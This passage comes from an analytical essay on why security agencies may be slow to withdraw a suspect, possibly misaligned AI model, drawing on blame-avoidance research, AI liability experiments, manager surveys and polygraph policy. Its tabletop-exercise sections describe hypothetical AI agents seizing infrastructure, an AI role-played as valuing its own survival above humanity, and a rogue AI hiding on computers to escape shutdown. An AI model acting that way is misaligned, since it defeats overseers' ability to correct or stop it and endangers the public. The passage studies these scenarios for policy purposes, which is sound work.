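A suspect AI model in daily use resembles a risky drug that is already on sale. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They varied the drug's risks and benefits and whether it was already on the market, and some participants felt accountable for their decisions.

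People accepted a drug more readily when it was expected to have larger benefits and fewer side effects. They were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was new and they felt accountable. When a new drug carried moderate or high risk, accountable participants also tended to postpone the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would have saved many more people than it killed. These participants also reasoned about the problem in more complex ways, so they were not being careless.

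Tetlock and Boettger's explanation for this is that loss aversion and blame avoidance reinforce each other when a change would harm identifiable people. Someone who approves a new drug can expect to hear from patients with side effects, but the patients it saves may never know they would otherwise have died.

If security officials behave in the same way, an agency might refuse a new model because of a fault that it tolerates in the model its analysts already use. Postponing an approval would also keep a new tool out, while postponing a withdrawal would keep an old one in use. This experiment comes close to the argument because it varied both accountability and whether the drug was already on the market. But judging a marketed drug acceptable is not quite the same as refusing to withdraw it. The most striking result was also that accountable people were strict with new drugs, which does not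 prove that accountability made them more lenient with old ones.

It is also unclear who the victims of a withdrawal would be. Losing a tool inconveniences analysts, but few people would call them victims. If an attack follows, its victims are identifiable, and a newspaper can print the date on which the agency stopped using the model. Fear of creating victims may therefore make officials most reluctant to withdraw a model in counterterrorism and least reluctant in routine office work.

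Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, describe a similar pattern at the US Food and Drug Administration. They argue that the agency worries too much about approving harmful drugs compared with keeping out useful ones, and that its desire to avoid blame makes this worse. But they also find that it is strongly averse to ambiguous risks, meaning those whose probability is unclear. Misalignment is such a risk, so a security agency with the same aversion might withdraw a suspect model more quickly than the blame argument predicts. But it might find the risk of losing the model just as ambiguous.

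Accountability sometimes weakens people's attachment to what is already in place. In *Consumer Choice of Default Options*, accountability made people choosing an investment strategy more likely to pick one that suited their attitude to risk and less likely to accept an unsuitable default. Changing an investment creates no victims, which may be why accountability helped in this case. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) review the research in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* and conclude that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the conditions.

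The audience is one of these conditions. Beck (2017), introducing an interview with Tetlock, notes that accountability sometimes leads people to conform to the views of whoever they answer to. An official whose superiors track how quickly staff deploy AI would then lean towards keeping a model. One who expected questions from a legislator worried about misalignment might lean towards withdrawing it.

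People also prefer existing arrangements when they have nobody to answer to. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four scenarios from a well-known 1988 paper with two groups of just over 300 Americans. In one scenario, people divided a highway safety budget between safer cars and safer roads. Everyone saw four possible divisions, but only some people were told that one of them was current. The odds of choosing a division were at least 2.5 times as high when it was the current one as when another division was.

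Xiao and colleagues found the same preference for the status quo, though weaker, in choices about investments and job offers, but little sign of it for the colour of a new car. They suggest this is because changing the colour costs nothing and has a predictable result, unlike changing jobs. Withdrawing an AI model would be costly and have many unpredictable effects, so officials would probably show status quo bias.

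Officials' reluctance would then have a third source besides mission need and fear of blame, since some would leave a model running just because it was already there. Anyone who attributed all unexplained reluctance to blame would therefore overestimate how much blame matters. Protecting officials from blame would also achieve less than the threshold calculation suggests.

### Harm from acting and from not acting

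People who show omission bias judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from not acting. Withdrawing a model is an action, while keeping it usually requires none. If the public and an official's superiors have this bias, they will blame the official more for a harmful withdrawal than for an equally harmful decision to keep the model.

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 results from 21 samples. The difference between acting and not acting was 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. They found some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. It was larger for moral judgments and blame than for people's own decisions. An official who sees no moral difference between the two choices might therefore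 still expect critics to see one, and choose with that in mind.

After compensating for the small number of studies, Yeung and colleagues found tentative evidence that the size of the effect also depends on a person's role. A bystander may have no duty to act, but a programme manager's job includes deciding whether a tool is fit for use. Critics may not accept that a manager who kept the model after a warning merely did nothing. The students in McGraw and colleagues' first study readily blamed a government for attacks it had only failed to prevent.

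The order in which people judge an act and an omission also affects their judgment. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* compared harmful acts and omissions for twelve offences. People who judged the omission first judged the act more harshly than the omission for all twelve, but among people who judged the act first, the difference disappeared for four. Perhaps someone who has just condemned an act finds it harder to excuse an omission with the same result. If so, an inquiry that examined both of an official's options might judge them more evenly than newspaper readers who hear only about the one that went wrong.

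Participants' answers on rating scales have no financial consequences for them, but experimenters have also used games with real money. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* found no sign that people's choices depended on whether generosity required action. It also describes earlier games in which one player divided money and others could punish an unfair division. DeScioli and colleagues made a selfish division the default, so that players could get it by doing nothing, although another available choice was better. Players left this default in place more often when someone could punish them. Recipients in a game by Cox and colleagues did punish selfish choices less often when the selfish option was the status quo.

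These results are good evidence that people choose inaction to avoid punishment and that inaction does protect them. Another of these experiments, by Coffman, supports Hood's account of how organisations avoid blame by arranging who is responsible. Observers punished players less for taking money through an intermediary than for taking it directly, even though the intermediary had to carry out the decision. But the stakes in these games were small compared with a career, and the players did not have to weigh a mission against their own risk of punishment.

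### After an earlier failure

Most experiments on omission bias present a decision with no history. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) varied what had happened before the decision. They described two soccer coaches, one who fielded three new players for the next match and one who left his team unchanged. Both teams then lost 3–0. Some participants read that both teams had lost their previous match 4–0, some that both had won it 4–0, and some read nothing about it.

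In the first experiment, 165 students judged whether a coach who had changed his team or one who had changed nothing would feel more regret. Of the 55 who knew nothing about the previous match, 41 expected more regret from the coach who had made changes. Of the 55 told that the previous match was a win, 50 did. Of the 55 told that it was a loss, 37 expected more regret from the coach who had changed nothing. In a second experiment, another 75 students rated how responsible each coach was for the defeat, on a scale from 1 to 7.

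| Previous match | Coach who changed the team | Coach who left it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Not mentioned | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Lost | 3.2 | 5.2 |

If people judge officials as these students judged coaches, blame would be most unequal when the model has a good record. An official who changes a model that has served analysts well for a year, like a coach who changes a winning team, would take most of the responsibility if a failure followed. One visible incident could reverse this, so that the official who did nothing would have more to fear.

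However, the earlier failure has to give a reason for change. In a third experiment, with 100 students, both coaches led amateur teams that had lost their previous match by a large margin. When the teams had lost to another amateur team, 42 of 50 students assigned more responsibility for the next defeat to the coach who changed nothing. When they had lost to professionals, which is no reason to change a team, only 28 of 50 did, a result not clearly different from an even split.

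People would therefore probably argue about whether an incident with an AI model revealed anything about the model. Officials who wanted to keep it could say that the task was unusually hard, that a user had given poor instructions, or that an older version was at fault. If critics believed them, the incident, like a defeat by professionals, would do little to shift the blame.

Officials can also act without withdrawing the model. The coach who escaped most of the responsibility had replaced three players and kept the rest, so a patch or a partial restriction might protect an official just as well as withdrawal. A different kind of earlier failure could push officials towards AI. If an agency had just missed an attack because its analysts were overwhelmed, people might expect it to adopt more tools, and withdrawing one would look perverse.

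The experiments are better evidence that history matters than of how much it matters. The participants were Dutch students judging imaginary coaches, and replacing a few players is easier than replacing a system that hundreds of analysts use. The regret measure also concerns what the coaches would feel, which may differ from what others would do to them. The responsibility ratings, which are closer to blame, reversed just as clearly.

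### Overriding an AI or working without one

Researchers have also asked potential jurors to judge doctors who work with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports one such experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, the 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. For the brain bleed, 72.9 percent held the radiologist liable when an AI had found it, compared with 50.0 percent when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 percent.

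The radiologist in this experiment who ignores the AI's alert and harms a patient resembles an official who ignores a written warning, such as a failed safety test, and keeps a model that later does harm. The results suggest that such a warning would make people blame the official considerably more, though not several times more. For the brain bleed, a correct alert made jurors about one and a half times as likely to find the radiologist liable. The same increase in blame for keeping a model would cut a blame-averse official's evidence threshold for withdrawing it by a third.

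The experiment is also relevant to the period after a withdrawal, when analysts work without the model. Bernstein said that missing an abnormality which an AI had correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it "with no AI in the first place". By the same reasoning, an agency might attract more blame by keeping a suspect model and telling analysts to distrust it than by withdrawing it, because the agency would have a record of every correct alert that an analyst rejected, and a withdrawn model would produce no alerts.

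But after a missed attack, critics could run the withdrawn model on the old reports and show that it would have found the plot. The official who withdrew it would then look less like a radiologist who had no AI and more like one who had overridden it. The developer, having lost a contract, would have a strong reason to run this test if it could get the data. The test would be easiest to pass if the developer already knew which report mattered, so a fair test would also have to count the model's false alarms.

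When the jurors learned that half the AI's alerts were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent. Penn State, whose researchers worked on a follow-up, also reports that disclosing error rates reduced perceived liability. This seems to conflict with McGraw and colleagues' finding that information about an attack's likelihood did not change blame. One explanation is that their ranking showed only an attack's relative likelihood, while an error rate shows how far a reasonable person should have trusted a particular alert. Bernstein's sample was also much larger.

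Despite outcome bias, an official who kept a model after a failed test could therefore probably reduce the blame by pointing out that most alarms are false. This supports the argument, because it makes keeping a suspect model safer for them. But an official who withdrew the model could also cite statistics in their defence, by showing how often it had missed threats while in use.

Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes the follow-up, in which nearly 300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. They were more lenient when the radiologist had read the scan twice. An official might reduce blame in the same way by asking for a second opinion before keeping a model, even if the decision stayed the same. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, cautions that the study may not predict what happens in real cases, and that nobody knows whether a second reading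 would help when the AI also misses the problem.

In experiments about choosing a treatment, rather than reading a scan, researchers can vary both what the AI recommends and whether the doctor follows it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 Americans and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a cancer patient whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend drug doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The decision always harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made it.

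Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and Germans, including 248 German doctors, in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The table gives the average ratings. A higher number means people thought the decision was more reasonable.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, Tobia and colleagues | US adults, Tacconelli and colleagues | German adults | German doctors |
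|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In every group, people thought it more reasonable for a doctor to accept standard advice from the AI than to reject it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, its advice conflicted with normal practice, and the doctor's response made much less difference to their judgments. Doctors were therefore safest from blame when they followed both the AI and normal practice. An official who keeps a model that everyone in the agency uses does both. If other agencies dropped the model, normal practice would change, and keeping it would offer less protection. This gives officials a reason to act together, as Weaver's account of blame avoidance also predicts.

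The penalty for rejecting standard advice was 1.9 points in Tobia and colleagues' American sample and 0.7 in the later one. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to follow AI would grow as its use became more common. The later result does not support that prediction, though we can't be sure that attitudes changed, because the samples and the wording of the question differ. If the smaller figure is more accurate, officials may have less to fear from rejecting an AI's advice than the first experiment suggested.

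The German doctors are perhaps the best stand-ins for the people who judge security officials. German courts rely heavily on medical experts, and an official with a secret programme likewise answers mostly to superiors and others who know the work. The doctors were generally more forgiving than the laypeople, but they still rated a colleague about 0.7 points lower for rejecting standard advice.

These experiments did not directly test how people would judge a withdrawal. Tobia and colleagues note that their experiment does not cover doctors who receive no AI advice. A doctor who rejects one recommendation still has the AI for the next patient, whereas an official who withdraws a model takes it away from everyone. People might think the withdrawal reckless, or they might respect an official who acted on a general doubt more than one who ignored advice in a single case.

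### Testing blame for a withdrawal

No participant in these experiments judged an official who had withdrawn a working AI system. Blame was also unusually easy to assign, because participants learned who had made the decision, and Tacconelli and colleagues told theirs to take it as settled that the decision had caused the harm. The experiments therefore measure how severely people blame someone they can already identify. They leave out traceability, which changed the official's threshold fourfold in the earlier example.

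A more direct experiment could have participants read about an agency that uses an AI model to search reports for terrorist plots. The model fails a safety test, and all participants learn how often the test gives false alarms and how useful the model has been. In one version, the official withdraws the model, and analysts miss a plot that kills 40 people. In another, the official keeps the model, which hides a report of the same plot, and 40 people die. Any difference in blame could come only from the decision and the way it led to the harm. Further versions could increase the harm from keeping the model tenfold to see how much the blame grows.

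To measure traceability, the researchers would have to stop telling participants whom to judge. They could give them a file on the disaster that contains either the order to withdraw the model or the test result that the official ignored, along with mentions of staff shortages, a late translation and a quarrel between two agencies. Participants would write down whom they blamed and why, and the share who named the official would be an estimate of traceability. Some files could contain a written warning and others only a remark in a meeting. Some could include an earlier incident, to test whether the reversal that Zeelenberg and colleagues found also applies to AI.

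The groups would need to be much larger than the 18 people in McGraw and colleagues' last study. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the average omission bias, researchers would need about 80 people in each group, or about 310 for a difference half that size. They should recruit some participants from among retired officials and oversight committee staff, because these groups resemble the people who would judge a secret withdrawal.

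A second experiment could study the decision itself. Serving or former officials would read the same evidence about a suspect model and state how probable misalignment would have to be before they withdrew it. Half would answer anonymously, and half would expect to explain their answer to a panel of senior colleagues. Some in each half would also be told that the agency had a tested fallback. If the officials who expected to explain their answer set a higher threshold, even when told of the fallback, mission need could not account for the difference. If they set the same threshold or a lower one, the result would count against the argument about blame, at least for decisions that officials know they will have to defend.

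## Surveys of officials and simulated crises

Officials know how often they act to avoid blame, which studies of how students and jurors assign it can't show. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"), surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. The managers first read a definition of a defensive decision as one in which a person passes over the best option for the organisation and picks one that protects them personally from later trouble. They then said how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component.

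Managers reported an average of 2.5 defensive decisions each. Four in five reported at least one, and 17 percent said that at least half of their decisions were defensive. Rank made no clear difference, so passing a decision about a suspect model up the hierarchy might not make it less defensive.

In the threshold calculation, keeping a model is a defensive decision when the danger looks probable enough to justify withdrawal in the public interest but not enough to outweigh an official's fear of blame. The survey suggests that managers often face such conflicts, but it does not show how far apart the two thresholds usually are.

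One in four is probably an underestimate. People dislike admitting to defensive decisions, even anonymously. The invitation also went down the hierarchy level by level, so a superior who feared awkward answers could choose not to forward it. An official who had come to believe that a doubtful model was safe would not count keeping it as defensive. However, the question asked only about a defensive "component", so some managers may have counted decisions that fear of blame influenced but did not change.

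### What managers were afraid of

When Artinger and colleagues asked for examples, 298 managers gave usable ones. In 35 percent of these, the manager wanted to avoid a conflict, usually with peers or subordinates. In another 19 percent, the manager gave in to pressure from superiors. Few managers worried about legal consequences, the main fear of doctors who order unnecessary tests.

Two of the examples resemble keeping a bad tool. One manager's office stayed with an outside IT service that it knew was very bad, hoping it would improve, when it should have made the effort to find another. The researchers classified this as a lack of motivation. Another manager was fairly sure that a senior colleague would do serious damage by staying in the team, but dreaded a confrontation and kept the colleague. Parts of the team's services then stalled for 16 months. Neither manager mentioned being blamed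 if a change went wrong.

An official who withdrew an AI model would have to argue with the analysts about it the same day, while blame for a missed attack might come months later or never. The wish to avoid that argument could therefore influence officials as much as the fear of an inquiry, and secrecy would not reduce that wish.

Blame within the team did matter. Managers answered eight questions about how their team treats failure, such as whether it first responds to an error by looking for the person responsible. Managers whose teams treated failure more constructively reported fewer defensive decisions (a correlation of −.31, or about a tenth of the variation). But the same people answered both sets of questions, so a manager's bad mood could have made both sets of answers more negative.

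A later experiment makes it more likely that the team's approach is a cause of defensive decisions. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. They made more defensive decisions when it was unsafe to admit mistakes and the leader also seemed inauthentic. An authentic leader made up for the lack of safety, so the head of an agency may be able to reduce defensiveness without changing the whole culture.

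Political exposure had less effect than the managers thought. Many said politics contributed to defensive decisions, but managers whose work was directly influenced by the elected local government reported no more such decisions than the others. Artinger and colleagues suspect that managers partly used politics as a scapegoat. This makes it easier to extend Weaver's ideas about politicians to officials unknown to voters.

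Defensive decisions can be risky. Before the financial crisis of 2008, some managers bought investments they thought overvalued because everyone else was buying them. Keeping a suspect model because every other agency uses it would be a similar mistake. Officials can also protect themselves by doing nothing. Battini and Decarolis point out in *Defensive Administration* that much of administrative law guards against officials who serve some private interest. They are concerned instead with officials who fail to act, or choose a worse course, because they fear a personal loss.

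The official may never see the evidence. Artinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which 85 percent of employees had at least once been too afraid to raise a problem with their superiors. An analyst who noticed something odd in a model's work might also keep quiet, and then the official's threshold would not matter.

A German public administration lacks the secrecy and stakes of an intelligence service, so the survey gives only a rough idea of how security officials behave. Still, most of the managers surveyed admitted to something very like weighing blame, which makes it hard to dismiss the premise that officials do so.

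### Playing with no career at stake

In a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of decision-makers and talk through an invented crisis. They may fear looking foolish in front of colleagues, but they will not lose their jobs over what they decide. Exercises are therefore poor tests of how blame affects decisions, but better tests of the effects of uncertainty and dependence. They closely resemble the earlier thought experiment in which nobody could ever find out who had made the decision.

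*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which the research organisation RAND held over two months from spring 2025. Players acted as the principals of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, all the players were officials.

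In the first of two turns, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
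| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

The players saw that they could not prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time. They therefore wanted a way to find out quickly where an AI agent came from, who owned it, and whether it had done harm by accident or on purpose. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

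The exercise can't show how hard attribution would be in reality, because the designers withheld the attacker's identity at first, but it does show how much the right response depends on attribution. An agency whose model had deleted files might suspect a foreign hacker, a careless user or the model itself, and withdrawing the model would be the obvious remedy only if the model were responsible.

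Doubt about what caused the harm would also protect an official who had kept the model. In the earlier example, the blame-averse official's threshold after a written warning was 25 percent. If investigators recognised the model as the cause of only half the harm it did, the threshold would double to 50 percent. Better tools for tracing harm to an AI would therefore make written warnings more effective.

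Some measures made sense to the players regardless of who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Barring a suspect model from sensitive networks would similarly limit the damage whether the model was misaligned or a hacker had taken control of it. This gives an official who is unsure of the cause another reason to restrict a model before withdrawing it.

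### Switching systems off

In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down robots and other machines that might be infected, and to disconnect critical infrastructure before the attack reached it. But they doubted that the government could do this, because they did not know which systems were most vulnerable, private companies owned many of the machines, and a broad shutdown might itself do great harm. They asked for shutdown switches, manual backups and a list of what to unplug. Their difficulty was the lack of a fallback, which protection from blame would not have solved.

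Smith and colleagues record no proposal to switch off AI models that the government itself was using. This is weak evidence of reluctance, because the scenario focused on agents loose in other people's systems and included no question about the government's own. In every run, at least some players wanted to keep developing AI during the crisis to defend against AI-enabled attacks, which is stronger evidence. An agency that suspected one of its models might similarly want AI to search the logs for evidence, and the suspect model might be the best one it had.

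Agencies could prepare by rehearsing a withdrawal. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes an April 2026 exercise that brought 14 senior executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to the Pentagon to speed up the adoption of AI agents in cyber defence. A withdrawal exercise could use the same format. Organisers could announce halfway through that one company's agent had come under suspicion, and time how long the players took to manage without it. They could also begin to test the effect of blame by telling half the groups to expect a mock inquiry afterwards, at which each player would have to defend his or her decisions by name.

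### Depending on the developer's word

Senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a suspect product more directly in three exercises held by RAND. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in each session. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

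The players had no trustworthy way to assess the model independently, so they had to rely on the developer's account of its risks, which might be biased. They also lacked agreed criteria for when such attacks amount to a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

An official learns little from a developer's reassurance if the developer would give it anyway. Suppose that developers call a model safe 95 percent of the time when it is safe and 80 percent of the time when it is dangerous. If an official put the danger at 5.7 percent after a failed test, as in the earlier example, a reassuring statement should lower that only to about 4.9 percent, still almost twice the threshold in the public interest. An admission of danger should raise the estimate to about 20 percent. An official without an independent evaluator would therefore learn most from an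 admission of danger, which the developer has the least reason to make.

Acting against FlowGPT's developer, a national asset, would also have required the players to admit a failure of governance and accept political and economic damage. The threshold calculation left this out because it counted blame for withdrawal only if a mission then failed. An official who once championed a model can be embarrassed by its withdrawal even if no mission fails.

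Even slight embarrassment raises the threshold for withdrawing a model if it is certain. With a tested fallback and a written warning, the blame-averse official's threshold was 5 percent. It would rise to 17.5 percent if withdrawal were also sure to cause embarrassment one-fiftieth as bad as the blame for a mission failure. An agency could reduce this effect by giving the decision to someone who had no part in buying the model.

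These findings concern criminals misusing a model rather than a model that is itself misaligned, and the designers wrote both the state's backing and the lack of a reliable test into the scenario. The players' discomfort is informative, but the exercises can't show how often real governments will be in that position. In the second turn, a rival model appeared that was just as capable, had few safeguards, and was free to download, so restricting FlowGPT would have done much less to stop the criminals. This objection is weaker when an agency is considering withdrawing a misaligned model, because other people's access to a similar model doesn't make the misaligned one safer on the agency's own networks.

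### Players told that a model might be misaligned

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising played from 2020 to 2024. In the game, teams playing the United States, China and large technology companies race to build advanced AI. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy such a system the choice of delaying because of imminent safety concerns. No team ever chose to delay, although many of the players worked on AI or were training to.

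If the games were about 40 independent trials, this result would be compatible with a true rate of delay of up to about 7 percent. But they were hardly independent, since the same three people designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also rewarded players for winning the race, and a dice roll at the end usually decided whether the AI was safe.

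The players were also deciding whether to deploy a new system, not whether to withdraw one already in use. This arguably makes the result more striking, because omission bias should have favoured delay, which only required them to wait. With no careers at risk, they probably went ahead because they feared that a rival would deploy first. The games therefore suggest that competitive need can override safety concerns even without fear of blame.

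Some teams were more careful earlier. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall games in which players paused development before reaching the most advanced AI, which often averted a catastrophe. Players also tended to portray both governments as more responsible about safety than the companies. An agency may therefore find it easier to give up a model before a race becomes close than near its end.

Other exercises start from *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes one in which a dozen people played characters such as the US president, and he played the AI. Dice rolls gave the AI values that put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay in the newsletter The Real AI, includes a player's account of an exercise in Washington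 whose participants included current or former government officials. The AI went "conspicuously rogue", and the players shut AI down around the world, unplugging the servers.

So players will give up even the most useful AI if the evidence is clear enough. But the shutdown took a few months in the game, and by then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off the AIs that might have helped to fight it. Anyone who joins an exercise about *AI 2027* expects that the AI may be misaligned, so these players needed much less persuading than an official who has used a model for a year without trouble. One player's recollection of one game can't show how typical the decision was.

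*AI 2027* is fiction written as a forecast. Its two endings diverge when a committee votes on whether to keep using a suspect model, and in one of them the company shuts the model down. The vote shows what the forecasters thought was plausible, but it isn't evidence of how a real committee would decide.

The same goes for a later story by the group behind the forecast, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026). After a leaked memo and a week of ambiguous tests, the White House ends the use of a model that experts judge "more likely than not to be misaligned". A 50 percent threshold would be very high for withdrawing a model that might take over the world, yet the story lists a somewhat more competent US government among its assumptions. China freezes its stolen copies of the model only when its own model is nearly as capable, and the story suggests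 that countries without a good alternative would find the model harder to refuse.

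## Security tools that were kept, or dropped, after evidence against them

Real agencies have spent years deciding whether to give up security tools, whereas players in an exercise take an afternoon to decide what to do with an invented model. Auditors, inquiries and reporters have recorded some of the agencies' reasons. Four cases are well documented: lie detector tests for American security staff, behaviour detection at American airports, fake bomb detectors in Thailand and Iraq, and a phone records programme that the US National Security Agency (NSA) stopped on its own initiative.

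Critics usually question whether an AI model is safe, but with most of these tools they questioned whether the tool worked. An agency has no real mission need for a tool that does nothing, so if it is slow to withdraw one, fear of blame becomes a more likely explanation. But this holds only if the officials knew that the tool did nothing, and many apparently didn't.

### Polygraph screening in the United States

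A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while they answer yes-or-no questions, and an examiner judges from the charts whether the answers were honest. Investigators use it after a specific event, such as a theft of documents. Agencies also use it to screen staff when they know of no such event, which is harder because the questions have to be general.

The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, began polygraph screening in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets from them. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson thought testing about 800 people was enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Legislators had little to gain from agreeing with him so soon after a spy scandal. Congress wanted 13,000 people covered, and widened the programme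 again the next year.

The department also commissioned a scientific review, which came out in October 2002 and was published as the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It draws on 57 studies, nearly all about specific incidents such as mock crimes. The council found that polygraph tests in such cases tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". Their accuracy in screening is almost certainly lower. To show the consequences, the council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. The first three columns of figures below are the council's, and the last two are calculated from them.

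| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Innocent staff who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy | Likelihood ratio of a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% | 51 |

A failed polygraph on the sensitive setting is about as informative as the imaginary test of AI models described earlier, which had a likelihood ratio of 6. A failure on the strict setting is much stronger evidence of spying, but that setting misses eight spies in ten, so a pass lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.10 to 0.08 percent. An agency that tuned its tests of AI models to avoid false alarms would learn just as little when a model passed.

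The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening their employees. It accepted that screening might deter spies and prompt people to confess, but these benefits depend on people believing the test works, whether or not it does.

In April 2003 the Department of Energy proposed to keep its polygraph programme anyway. In its notice, *Office of Counterintelligence; Polygraph Examination Regulations* (2003), the department argued that even a strict polygraph would catch some people who should not see secrets. Congress had also told the department to minimise the risk of losing secrets, not to balance that risk evenly against harm to staff. The country was at war over weapons of mass destruction, so the department felt bound to avoid any step open to "misinterpretation as a relaxation of controls".

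That last phrase is about how a withdrawal would look, and it comes closer to blame avoidance than anything in the other official documents in these four cases. But the department may have been protecting secrets as well as its reputation, since foreign spies might try harder if they thought controls had been relaxed.

The argument about catching some spies also has some merit. If a failed test leads only to an investigation, the strict setting catches two spies and inconveniences 39 innocent people, which could be worthwhile where nuclear weapons are concerned. The council worried mainly that managers who trust the polygraph too much might relax the other checks that would have caught the remaining eight.

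Five months later the deputy secretary, McSlarrow (2003), testified in *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy* that he found the council's concerns compelling. He recommended cutting mandatory screening from potentially more than 20,000 people to about 4,500, with some 6,000 others liable to random tests. He did not want to abandon screening, partly because other agencies reported that it had exposed applicants sent by foreign governments and had drawn admissions from employees who had passed on secrets. The final rule, in October 2006, required a specific cause for screening, except in some random tests. The department then expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people, about a tenth of the original number. The department took four years to restrict the tool and never fully withdrew it, as the threshold calculation would lead us to expect of officials who fear blame, though a sensible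 official might do the same with a weak but useful test.

The Defense Department's polygraph tests rose from 11,566 to 24,206 over roughly the decade to 2011, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which follows government secrecy. Neither figure includes two intelligence agencies; with them, the later total was 43,434. Defence officials pointed to 3,903 admissions of misconduct in a single year, about one for every eleven tests, and said that most of the information would not otherwise have come to light. Many of the admissions concerned minor matters. Still, officials could defend the polygraph by citing thousands of successes, and nobody knew how many spies had passed it.

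The CIA has cited classified research that supports the polygraph. The Congressional Research Service also describes an older finding that NSA officials cared more about what people admitted during a test than about its result, so a study of the test's accuracy would not measure what they valued most.

The same scientific review led to a large cut in one department but not in another. Leaver's model of regulators suggests that the difference may depend on who can complain. At the Energy Department, the test might wrongly accuse leading scientists, who protested loudly. Two senators who criticised the programme, Pete Domenici and Jeff Bingaman, represented New Mexico, home to two of the three weapons laboratories. Applicants whom an intelligence agency rejects after a polygraph rarely have such allies.

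A more recent episode fits this explanation. Salon (2025) reports that the Pentagon began giving polygraph tests to senior officers and staff to find leakers, then stopped after a senior adviser complained to the White House that he was an unfair target. The order to stop came within days, so an agency can drop a tool quickly when someone with enough influence objects. Officials soon returned to the idea. In October 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported a plan for random polygraphs at Pentagon headquarters, and *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) describes new tests in August 2026. Leak hunts are closer to investigations of specific incidents, where the polygraph does better than in screening, but asking dozens of people about any contact with journalists is vague in much the same way as screening.

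### Behaviour detection at US airports

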